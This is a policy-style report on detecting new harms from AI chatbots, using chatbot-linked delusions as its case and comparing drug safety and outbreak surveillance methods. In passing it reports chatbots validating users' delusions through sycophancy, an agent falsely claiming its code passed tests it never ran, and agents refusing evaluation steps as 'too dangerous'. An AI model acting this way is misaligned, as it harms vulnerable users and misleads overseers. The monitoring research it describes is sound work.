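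In early August, according to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued the company over his suicide, and OpenAI then admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The lawsuit concerned suicide rather than delusions, but it increased attention to both. By November, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

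OpenAI published its first count on 27 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

The figure of 560,000 includes people who were already ill, so it is not a count of people ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement could greatly alter it. If the software wrongly flagged 0.03% of all users, 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Later estimates of self-harm conversations are based on the same publication's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning.

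OpenAI also began to track how its models responded. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard release tests.

### What doctors had written down

The first detailed clinical report of a case came in late 2025. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. In her conversation logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief. She recovered with treatment, but relapsed three months later after stopping her antipsychotic medication and returning to the chatbot.

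Doctors had recorded possible cases earlier without connecting them, and researchers recognised the pattern only when they searched the records. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how they searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. The search covered notes written up to 12 June 2025, the day before the Times story. They found 38 patients whose notes were consistent with harm, including 11 with delusions.

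Another Danish patient shows how a doctor could miss the connection. At a psychiatric emergency department in 2025, he mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but staff did not ask more about them. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted its author. The article thus helped lead his psychiatrist to read the conversations and see how consistently ChatGPT had supported his beliefs.

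### First trace and lead time by channel

Without a daily count of coverage in ten national outlets, an analyst can only estimate when the harm became salient. The table uses 13 June 2025, when the Times story appeared. That month, views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300.

| Channel | First trace | Recognition as a kind of harm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Østergaard's editorial | None, because it was a prediction | August 2023, before any verified case | About 22 months |
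| Emails to OpenAI's leaders | March 2025 | March 2025 at the earliest | 104 days at most |
| Users on Reddit | By 4 May 2025 | By 4 May 2025 | At least 40 days |
| Press | 2023, in reports on Chail | 4 May 2025 | 40 days |
| OECD monitor | July 2023, in its entry on Chail | 20 May 2025 | 24 days |
| AI Incident Database | 2023 reports on Chail | 13 June 2025 or later | Zero or negative |
| OpenAI's analysis of conversations | Probably the first ChatGPT cases | August 2025 at the earliest | Minus 49 days at best |
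| Published tests of chatbots | None known | September 2025 | Minus 80 to minus 109 days |
| Clinical case reports | Notes from before 13 June 2025 | Late 2025 | About minus 5 months |
| Analysis of trends on Reddit | May 2024 | June 2026 | About minus 12 months |

If the harm instead became salient on 4 May, every lead time is 40 days shorter. The OECD monitor's lead time becomes minus 16 days, so its entry came at about the same time as the wider press coverage. The emails to OpenAI would still have a lead time of 34 to 64 days if someone recognised the pattern in March.

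The detection lag depends on whether Chail's case was the first. If it was, the Rolling Stone report came more than three years later. If the first case was one of those from March 2025, the report came about one to two months later.

The row for published tests refers to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early test of whether chatbots reinforce delusions in simulated conversations. The table omits legal reporting duties because none of the AI-specific rules discussed earlier applied in spring 2025. Some users complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Gizmodo describes a complaint from Utah that ChatGPT was advising a person's son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

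### Foreseen but not monitored

The table supports the view that the harm was foreseen but unmonitored. Østergaard described it almost two years before most people had heard of it, and AI researchers had described the sycophancy that probably contributed. OpenAI's staff could have looked for distress earlier without any new scientific idea, by analysing a sample of conversations as they did after releasing GPT-5 in August, but they had been searching for other harms.

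The harm was arguably also new to OpenAI. A prediction in a psychiatric journal would not have helped if nobody at the company had read it, and Kwon said the behaviour in the March emails was unfamiliar. Østergaard was mainly concerned about people prone to psychosis, while several later cases involved people with no known history of it. The company's earlier worries about Replika concerned a companion app, not a general assistant that people used for work.

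This defence is stronger for the delusions than for the sycophancy. OpenAI had already told its models to avoid sycophancy but had no release test for it. A test would probably have made the April update harder to approve, even if nobody had thought about psychosis, but it might not have prevented the cases that began under earlier versions.

The earliest signs reached people who were free to notice anything odd, such as a psychiatrist experimenting with a chatbot, staff testing how a model felt to use, and executives reading strange emails. OpenAI's measurements of user satisfaction suggested that nothing was wrong. Even its 2026 search for users whose moods were worsening could miss someone who was delighted by a grandiose delusion.

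### Disputes about cause

Nobody knows how many of these people would have developed delusions without a chatbot. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons. Among the 700 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in August 2025, that would be:

700,000,000 × 0.0002 = 140,000 people a year

The rate is invented, but at any similar rate, reporters could easily find dozens of people who became ill while using ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT had no effect. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) points out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions. A commenter on Transformer's roundup adds that American emergency visits for mental health had stayed flat. That is evidence against a very large epidemic, but a national total could hide several thousand extra cases.

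The conversation logs are better evidence that chatbots contributed, because they record what the chatbot told the user as the beliefs developed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from users and people close to them. Of these, 102 clearly described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Only 5.9% of all 185 reports mentioned earlier psychosis. But people volunteered these accounts, and nearly half were second-hand.

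Even detailed clinical cases leave other explanations open. The woman whom Pierre and colleagues describe had barely slept and was taking a prescription stimulant. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that they can, but that testing the hypothesis matters more than his opinion. He has called for experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its users.

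### How hindsight flatters the early signs

The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. Krueger and Kwon described their concerns to reporters after the harm had become notorious. In March 2025, an enthusiastic email about the mysteries of the universe could have come from a satisfied user. Østergaard's editorial was one of many warnings about chatbots, and judging how useful it was as a warning would require counting the predictions that failed.

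*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) has the same difficulty. It finds that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about emotional attachment to it, began rising soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Its proposed monitor could have detected the rise by October 2024, about eight months before the Times story. But many people use ChatGPT for therapy or become attached to it without having delusions, and the researchers chose these topics knowing what had happened. A monitor running in 2024 might also have flagged many other growing topics, and someone would have had to decide which to investigate.

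## How drug safety and disease surveillance find new hazards

Psychiatric notes in Denmark contained possible cases of chatbot-linked delusions, but nobody connected the cases until researchers searched for them. By contrast, a doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it to a regulator, whose staff can compare the report with millions of others. Regulators have looked for unknown side effects this way for decades, and public health agencies have looked for outbreaks of unfamiliar diseases. Researchers have measured how early both kinds of search find new hazards.

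### Reports of suspected side effects

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators rely on spontaneous reporting once a drug is on sale. Doctors, pharmacists and patients describe any reaction they suspect, without having to prove that the drug caused it. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for these groups but mandatory for manufacturers. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) describes the public dashboard that the FDA opened in March 2026, which covers more than 32 million reports.

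*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) introduced a simple statistic to help staff decide which reports to examine. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain reaction with the same share for other drugs. The counts below come from *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, with dulaglutide, a similar diabetes drug, in American reports from 2018 to 2024.

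| | Reports of panic attacks | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | A = 87 | B = 33,180 | 33,267 |
| Dulaglutide | C = 28 | D = 54,254 | 54,282 |

PRR = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]

PRR = (87 / 33,267) / (28 / 54,282) = 0.262% / 0.052% = 5.1

Panic attacks therefore make up about five times as large a share of semaglutide's reports. Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal, meaning a possible hazard worth investigating, if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. A chi-squared value that high makes chance an unlikely explanation. Here it is about 69, so the result easily meets the criteria.

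But Evans and colleagues compared each drug with the whole database, and semaglutide would fail on that comparison. Melamed and colleagues found a reporting odds ratio of 1.85 against all other drugs, and this measure is almost identical to the PRR when a reaction is rare. Whether semaglutide shows a signal therefore depends on which drugs it is compared with.

The PRR needs no information about how many people take a drug, and it can tolerate severe under-reporting. According to an estimate in *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, spontaneous reporting misses about 95% of reactions. If it missed 95% of every kind, all four cells of the table would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would not change. However, at that rate about 60 people would have to suffer a reaction before three reports arrived.

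The ratio also depends on what else people report. If people had filed another 33,267 reports about semaglutide, all about nausea, its PRR for panic attacks would have halved to 2.5, though the drug would have been no safer. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore warns that such ratios cannot establish how common a reaction is or whether the drug caused it. It also cites a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link.

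### How early the statistics gave a signal

*Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), a study funded by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), tested the PRR on past reports. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 reactions to the official information for 191 products. The study classed 405 of these as medically important and checked whether the PRR would have flagged them before the usual methods did.

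| When the PRR flagged the reaction | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the usual methods | 217 | 54% |
| After the usual methods | 79 | 20% |
| Not during the study period | 109 | 27% |

The PRR flagged 217 reactions first, by an average of 2.45 years. This is good evidence that counting can help find side effects missing from a drug's label. The workload would have been moderate, with staff assessing 7.2 signals for each one that came early.

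Regulators could have gained at most 2.45 years on average, because staff would have needed time to investigate each signal before recognising a hazard. The average also leaves out the 188 reactions that the PRR flagged late or missed. The study recommends using the PRR alongside the older methods.

Most signals concern reactions that doctors already know about. When Evans and colleagues tried the PRR on 15 new drugs in Britain, it produced 481 signals in three years. Of these, 70% were known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illnesses. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation.

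Slow reporting delays signals even for known side effects. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* examines the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, whose label already warned of severe muscle breakdown when it launched in the United States in August 2003. The paper reports that the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) signal for this reaction appeared five to seven months after launch, but would have appeared within about a month if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction. For three reactions missing from other drugs' labels at launch, the FDA issued its first advisories 20 to 30 months after the drugs went on sale.

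Researchers have also searched health records directly for reactions that no doctor suspected, with disappointing results so far. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes three such searches by the FDA that found no new hazards. In another project, researchers reviewed about 500 statistical signals from British primary care records and dismissed more than 400 at the first check. Of over 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% drew on epidemiological data, usually to assess a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere.

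### Why a new syndrome can escape the count

Software can calculate a PRR only for a reaction that has a code. Most reports use codes from MedDRA, a medical dictionary with more than 80,000 terms. *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms* explains that analysts often have to group similar terms, such as those for different kinds of hepatitis, before a signal appears. If six reports of one new illness are split evenly among three codes, no code reaches the minimum of three cases.

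*A case report*, a study of how to group such terms, explains that precise codes preserve what the doctor saw but leave sparse data for statistical analysis. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* describes a newer method that lets each term borrow evidence from terms with similar meanings. That should help when doctors describe one illness in several ways. It may help less with a syndrome whose symptoms have not been linked before, because the terms for them will not have similar meanings.

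Doctors found the best-known example, thalidomide, without any such statistics. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched it in the late 1950s as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case of phocomelia, a severe shortening or absence of the limbs, to 1956. Around 1960, doctors in several countries began to see many babies with this very rare condition. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, they considered a genetic cause, pollution and nuclear radiation before the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked the condition to thalidomide in November 1961. William McBride suggested the same link in Australia around that time.

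Thalidomide's birth defects were detected about five years after the first case. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* credits "alert practitioners" with detecting them promptly, which is fair if the delay is measured from the surge in cases. About 10,000 affected children had been born by the time countries withdrew the drug in 1961 and 1962. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that the manufacturer advertised it as completely safe until the German ban.

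Another doctor, Leslie Florence, had already noticed that some long-term users developed tingling, coldness and cramps, which subsided when they stopped taking the drug. Florence warned in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* that thalidomide could be toxic, but the letter gave no reason to look at newborns. A modern database might have revealed the birth defects sooner, because the condition was so rare that a few reports would have stood out. But someone would still have had to suspect a pill the mother had taken months before the birth.

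Doctors and regulators were much faster in 2021, when a few people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed both blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. *Post COVID-19 Vaccine Related Cerebral Venous Sinus Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia* dates the first observations to late February. By 10 March, the EMA knew of 30 cases of clotting among more than 5 million recipients in Europe, according to *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination*.

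The total alone would not have caused alarm. If 1 in 1,000 adults has a blood clot each year, a round figure for illustration, the number expected among 5 million people in any two weeks is:

5,000,000 × 0.001 × (2 / 52) ≈ 190

The combination of low platelets with clots in unusual places, often the veins that drain the brain, stood out. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* describes how spontaneous reports from several countries revealed this new syndrome, and the EMA alerted doctors and the public on 18 March, about three weeks after the first observations. Clinicians had to recognise that the two findings were connected, and the reporting system then let them learn that colleagues abroad had seen the same combination.

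### When publicity raises the number of reports

Stimulated reporting, the rise in reports that follows publicity, is also known as notoriety bias. New Zealand had a clear case after patients switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* compares the monthly number of reports before and during the coverage:

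| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| After print stories | 25.5 |
| During four months of television stories | 79.25 |

Some of the extra reports may have described real symptoms. In a nocebo response, a person feels ill because they expect harm, so publicity can increase both symptoms and reports of them.

Publicity also seems to explain much of the semaglutide signal. European regulators began a safety review in July 2023 after an alert from Iceland. Melamed and colleagues found that panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42 in 2023–2024. When they used only reports from before the review and adjusted for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug, the odds ratio compared with dulaglutide fell to 1.38 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.75).

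That interval is too wide to rule out a doubled rate of reporting. But randomised trials and other comparative studies did not show a consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety either, so publicity and differences between patients are more likely explanations.

Public attention to a drug does not always produce a sudden jump in reports. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) studied 11 drug ingredients that European regulators had placed on a public list for extra monitoring. They found no immediate rise in reports for any of them, although reporting increased gradually. This may be because an official list reaches fewer people than television.

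Stimulated reports can be useful for tracking. Reports of muscle breakdown in France more than doubled after a warning in 2001, perhaps because doctors had learned to recognise it. In detection, stimulated reports mostly produce false patterns. *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports* grouped Danish reports about the HPV vaccine by their symptoms, an open-ended search that could have revealed a new syndrome but found little support for one. One of its four clusters probably reflected increased attention in clinics and the media to chronic fatigue and a heart rate disorder.

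### Counting diagnoses and reading the news

In traditional disease surveillance, doctors and laboratories report cases of listed diseases, such as measles and cholera, and officials look for unusual increases. Event-based surveillance instead collects accounts of anything that might be an outbreak, including news stories and messages from local observers, so a cluster of unexplained pneumonia can be reported before anyone knows the cause.

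*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* and *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* describe three of the main systems:

- ProMED's expert moderators assess local news, official reports and accounts from people in the affected area.
- GPHIN, which Canada's public health agency runs, uses software and human analysts to sort news in nine languages.
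- HealthMap relies largely on software to sort and map official and informal sources in 15 languages.

ProMED issued early alerts about SARS and about the unusual pneumonia in Wuhan in December 2019, as *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness* recounts. HealthMap's sources include ProMED's reports, so the two systems are not fully independent, and alerts from both may come from one observer.

False alarms are common but manageable. In *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza*, 71% of the reports HealthMap collected were relevant, as were 83% of those from PADI-web, a similar tool. Many of the discarded articles still contained useful background on the disease. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* cites a Dutch evaluation in which ProMED was sensitive but not very specific, and added limited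 value to other sources.

There is less evidence about unfamiliar diseases. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, noted that nobody had systematically evaluated event-based surveillance worldwide. They began with seasonal influenza in 24 countries, where the dates of real epidemics are available for comparison. Those dates make influenza a good test of timing, but it is one of the best-known diseases.

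### How long outbreaks took to discover

In a 2010 study of outbreaks from 1996 to 2009, Chan and colleagues found a median of 23 days from the start of an outbreak to its discovery, and 32 days to the first public communication about it. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* extended the study to 347 outbreaks:

| Milestone | Median days from the start of the outbreak |
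|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 |
| Public communication | 32 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 36 |
| Report by the World Health Organization | 49 |

People typically discovered an outbreak about two weeks before a laboratory confirmed what it was. Surveillance that waited for a confirmed diagnosis would have lost that time. The median delay in discovering an outbreak ranged from five days in the Western Pacific to 27 in Africa.

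Discovery became faster by an average of 5.5% a year. New international health rules took effect in 2007, but *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* found the largest before-and-after improvement around 2005, so the rules cannot explain all of the improvement. The SARS epidemic of 2003 had already pushed many countries to improve their surveillance.

These delays probably make surveillance look better at finding new hazards than it is. The sample came from the World Health Organization's outbreak news, so it excluded outbreaks that nobody ever recognised. Cholera accounted for 93 of the 347 outbreaks, and only a few involved a newly discovered pathogen.

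More recent studies often report shorter delays. Bochner and colleagues found a median of six days, though they studied different countries and defined detection differently. *Exploring the burden of cholera in the WHO African region*, which covers 2000 to 2023, reports that six countries mostly detected cholera outbreaks on the day they began, while Angola took a median of 29 days. Fast detection did not guarantee control, since Cameroon was among the six and took a median of 534 days to end its outbreaks.

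### Google Flu Trends and the 2009 pandemic

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Google compared 50 million common searches with official data from 2003 to 2007 and chose the 45 whose popularity best matched the number of visits. The estimates were available about a day after each week ended, while the national figures took one to two weeks.

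Google Flu Trends launched in November 2008, and a new strain of influenza, H1N1, reached the United States the following spring. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the service's estimates with visits to doctors, after subtracting the illness expected without an epidemic. For the first wave, Google's estimate of this excess illness was 3% of the excess that doctors recorded nationally.

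*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by staff of Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, suggests several reasons. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than expected. The pandemic also began in spring, when sick people may search with different words than in winter. Many people did search for "swine flu", but the model left out such terms because they had not matched earlier flu seasons, so the method was bound to exclude the best clue that something new was happening.

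Cook and colleagues judge the system more favourably than Olson and colleagues do. They found a correlation of 0.91 between its estimates and official figures over the whole pandemic, but only 0.29 for the first wave, after leaving out two weeks of intense media attention. Olson and colleagues found a much closer match in timing for the early wave, but the estimates were still far too low. A system can follow the shape of an epidemic and still give no warning if its estimates stay too low to cause alarm.

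Google retrained the model in September 2009 on data that included the first wave, and its correlation for that wave rose to 0.95. The searches therefore contained a usable signal, but Google could find it only after official surveillance had revealed what to look for. The retrained model then overestimated the 2012–13 epidemic by a factor of 2.7. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, attributes the overestimates partly to news coverage that made people search for flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

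### What carries over to AI

The PRR could be useful for AI because it can be calculated without knowing how many people use a system, which outsiders seldom know. Analysts would need a large collection of reports that name the product and describe the harm consistently, which the public incident databases do not yet provide. They could also compare reports from before and after publicity, as Melamed and colleagues did. Event-based surveillance is easier to imitate, since its moderators can pass on an unexplained problem without first choosing a category.

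Clinicians are harder to replace. A patient with a strange clot goes to hospital, where staff run tests, ask about recent medicines and compare the case with others they have seen. Someone who loses money or friends after following a chatbot's advice may see no professional, and the psychiatric staff in Denmark did not ask further questions when a patient mentioned ChatGPT. But a stored conversation records exactly what the system told the user, while a drug report may omit even the patient's age.

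A drug also stays much the same from year to year, so regulators can pool reports from different periods and countries. Two people who used ChatGPT a month apart may have used models that behaved differently, and OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic April 2025 update within three days of releasing it. A method that needs years of reports might identify a harm only after the model that caused it is no longer in use, although the finding could still help if later models have the same fault.

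Finally, health officials often know how many people have received a treatment. By September 2021, British regulators had received 421 reports of clots with low platelets. They also knew how many vaccine doses had been given, so they could estimate a rate of 15.1 cases per million first or unknown doses and weigh this rare danger against the benefits of vaccination. For AI, the developer usually holds the equivalent figure on how widely a model is used, and nobody may have it for a model that people run on their own computers.

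## Designs for finding harms nobody has named

Doctors examine patients without knowing what they will find, whereas AI monitoring more often starts from a list of known violations. Developers, regulators and researchers could make their searches more open-ended and test whether those searches find new harms.

### Random samples read without a checklist

A developer can draw conversations at random, use software to remove identifying details, and ask people to read them without a list of violations to look for. Each reader notes what the user wanted, what the system did and who might be worse off as a result.

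If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 / p.

| Harm occurs in | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of one case | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
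| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

The sample in the last row would take one reader more than five years of full-time work. A single case would seldom reveal a pattern, and a 95% chance of finding at least three would require about 630,000 conversations, or twice as many if readers missed half the cases.

Small samples are still useful for finding more common harms. A team that reads 1,000 conversations a month has a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs in one in 334 conversations within a month, and a 70% chance of seeing one that occurs in one in 10,000 within a year. The team can also estimate how common each harm is, because press attention cannot influence which conversations it reads.

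Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend reading extra transcripts from rare but important groups, and any that look odd, such as ones where an agent succeeded suspiciously quickly. In their example, a test of hacking ability produced unexpectedly low scores. They read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed some clear refusals.

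Choosing the right group to sample can greatly reduce the number of conversations a team has to read. Suppose people who use a chatbot every day account for 1% of conversations but half the cases of a one-in-100,000 harm. The rate in their conversations is one in 2,000, so reading about 6,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding a case. But the team may choose the wrong group, so it should keep part of the sample random.

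More efficient methods exist for studying rare behaviour, but they start from a description of it, so they would not help with a harm that nobody had described. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a specified behaviour will appear when a model receives up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates ways to generate likely examples of a chosen behaviour.

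### Language models as readers

A language model can read far more than people can. At the rate Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio, processing 300,000 conversations would cost about $150. It is less certain that a model would notice what matters without a checklist.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, tested software that identifies types of failure in records of AI agents at work. The software follows grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers label what they see, group the labels and revise the groups as they read more. On three sets of tasks, it recovered between 74% and 91% of the types of failure that human experts had listed, and it found some they had not. For example, the experts had a single category for inefficient plans in online shopping tasks. The software identified a distinct problem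 within it, in which agents kept switching between turning pages and starting again without using what they had learned.

The software stops when further records add few new categories, and it merges new categories into existing ones where it can. Both rules make a rare harm less likely to get its own category. The experts had studied about 500 records for each set of tasks, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 records has a 5% chance of appearing in 500. A list of categories can therefore look complete even though it omits the rarest failures.

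*TraceDance* (2026) describes a similar search of real use. One model read 10,000 sessions from each of two agent tools, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and extracted anything that looked undesirable. A stronger model grouped the findings. The researchers then selected recurring types they could locate in the logs, such as an agent's claim that its code had passed tests it never ran. This is a sensible way to build tests for common faults, but it might exclude the first case of a new harm because that case has not yet recurred. A developer could keep the findings that did not recur and compare later ones with them.

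### What classifiers file under "other"

If a list of harms has an "other" category, a harm without a name may well end up there. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, argues that people use such categories to stay focused on their main problem, and so rarely examine what is in them. One of her examples is the early AIDS epidemic, when health officials associated the disease with gay men, and puzzling cases among blood transfusion recipients and health workers remained uncategorised for several years. Official classifications also often put anything rare in the residual category, which Star points out would include the prime minister under the rule for occupations in Australia and New Zealand.

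A large share of incidents can fall outside a system's listed categories. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security risks. The models' consensus was that 2,394 incidents (36%) fitted none of the risks. These included familiar harms outside the list's subject, such as biased hiring tools and mistakes by facial recognition software. A reviewer looking for new harms could sort the 2,394 again with a broader list, then read the incidents that still did not fit.

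Some classifiers have to choose a named category every time, which hides the problem. One that Lambros and Wilson examined found none of the incidents that a human reviewer had placed outside all 20 risks, while another model found about half. Dubois and colleagues suggest offering an "other" category and asking the model to explain each use of it. A weekly review could then have three parts:

1. Software reports the share of cases under "other", because an unexplained rise could be the first sign of a new harm.
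2. Software groups the explanations, and analysts read examples from each group along with a random selection of the rest.
3. Analysts read cases on which several classifiers disagreed, and some from categories where mistakes are common.

The third part is necessary because a new harm can also be given the wrong label. In Lambros and Wilson's data, only 13% of the incidents that the models labelled as attacks on certain AI databases were such attacks. The review would still miss threats that have not yet caused incidents. Security experts ranked attacks on AI systems' long-term memory fourth among the 20 risks, but the data contained almost no examples.

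### Panels of users and reports from professionals

Logs rarely show what happens to people after a conversation, but a panel study could. Researchers would recruit a representative group and ask its members every few months about their health, money, work and relationships. With permission, they would compare changes in the answers with each person's use of AI. They would not rely on members to say whether AI had harmed them, because many would not know. The group should include people who seldom use AI, for comparison.

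OpenAI's monthlong study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was a small version of this. If users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania at the rate OpenAI later estimated, a panel of 10,000 would include about seven such people in a given week. That might be enough for a researcher to notice similarities in their conversations. But people in crisis may stop answering, so staff would need to contact anyone who dropped out.

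Clinicians, teachers and lawyers see many people whom no panel has recruited. A teacher, for example, might notice that several pupils had picked up the same dangerous idea about a medicine. Westchester County in New York had a surveillance system that sorted emergency visits into eight groups of symptoms. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* reports that telephone calls from emergency staff revealed several reportable and unusual events over nine months.

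*A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* notes that professionals who serve as lookouts cover few people and may not recognise isolated cases. Suppose 500 doctors each see 1,000 patients a year, and a new chatbot harm affects one patient in 50,000. Together the doctors would see about ten cases a year, but there is only a 9% chance that any of them would see more than one. A central office that received all ten reports would be much more likely to notice a pattern.

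The office could use a short form that asks what happened, which AI product the person used and what seemed unusual. With enough reports, staff could use proportional reporting ratios to decide which to examine first. Matias and Zhang recommend that New York build infrastructure to make reporting easier, and that it set strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

### Protection for outsiders who report flaws

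Outside researchers can find a flaw before it hurts anyone, but a developer's terms of service may forbid the necessary tests. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, says companies often block safety research this way or suspend researchers who report flaws. It assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard set of promises that companies can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*). CyberScoop reports that the framework builds on a US Justice Department decision not to prosecute good-faith security research,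 and extends similar protection to work on AI safety and unintended behaviour. That extension matters for detection because a new harm may have nothing to do with security.

Companies can authorise tests only of systems they own or control. A researcher who suspected the same flaw in five companies' chatbots would need protection from all five, and someone would have to make sure each company received the report. The companies would also need staff who read unusual reports carefully. Allan Brooks did not find such staff when he contacted OpenAI's support desk.

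### Planting a harm to test the analysts

A surveillance team can learn how often it overlooks new harms by asking an outsider to plant complaints about invented ones. For example, the outsider could write 30 complaints about one harm from the invented meal planner and add them to a stream of real complaints over three months. The analysts would know that complaints are sometimes planted, but not when or what they describe. The outsider would record whether the analysts described the harm, how many complaints and days that took, and how many false patterns they reported in the same period. The outsider would then remove the invented complaints from the data.

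The team would need many such tests because a small number gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. If it found 15 of 20 planted harms, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. Some planted harms should be hard to find, such as complaints that describe the same illness in different words or do not mention AI.

Searchers can fail even when they know something is there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing games in which an AI investigator knew that each of 56 models had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

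### Replaying old data

Researchers can also check whether a method would have found a real harm sooner. They remove the harm's later name and category from old records, run the method on those records week by week in chronological order, and note when it first picks out cases of the harm.

*Semantic Scan* (2016) combines a replay with a planted harm. It tests software that reads the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The software looks for words that have recently begun to appear together, even if each is common on its own. The researchers used about 340,000 records from hospitals around Pittsburgh. For each of the ten most frequent diagnosis codes, they removed every record with that code, so that the illness was new to the software. They then put some of the removed notes back as a simulated outbreak.

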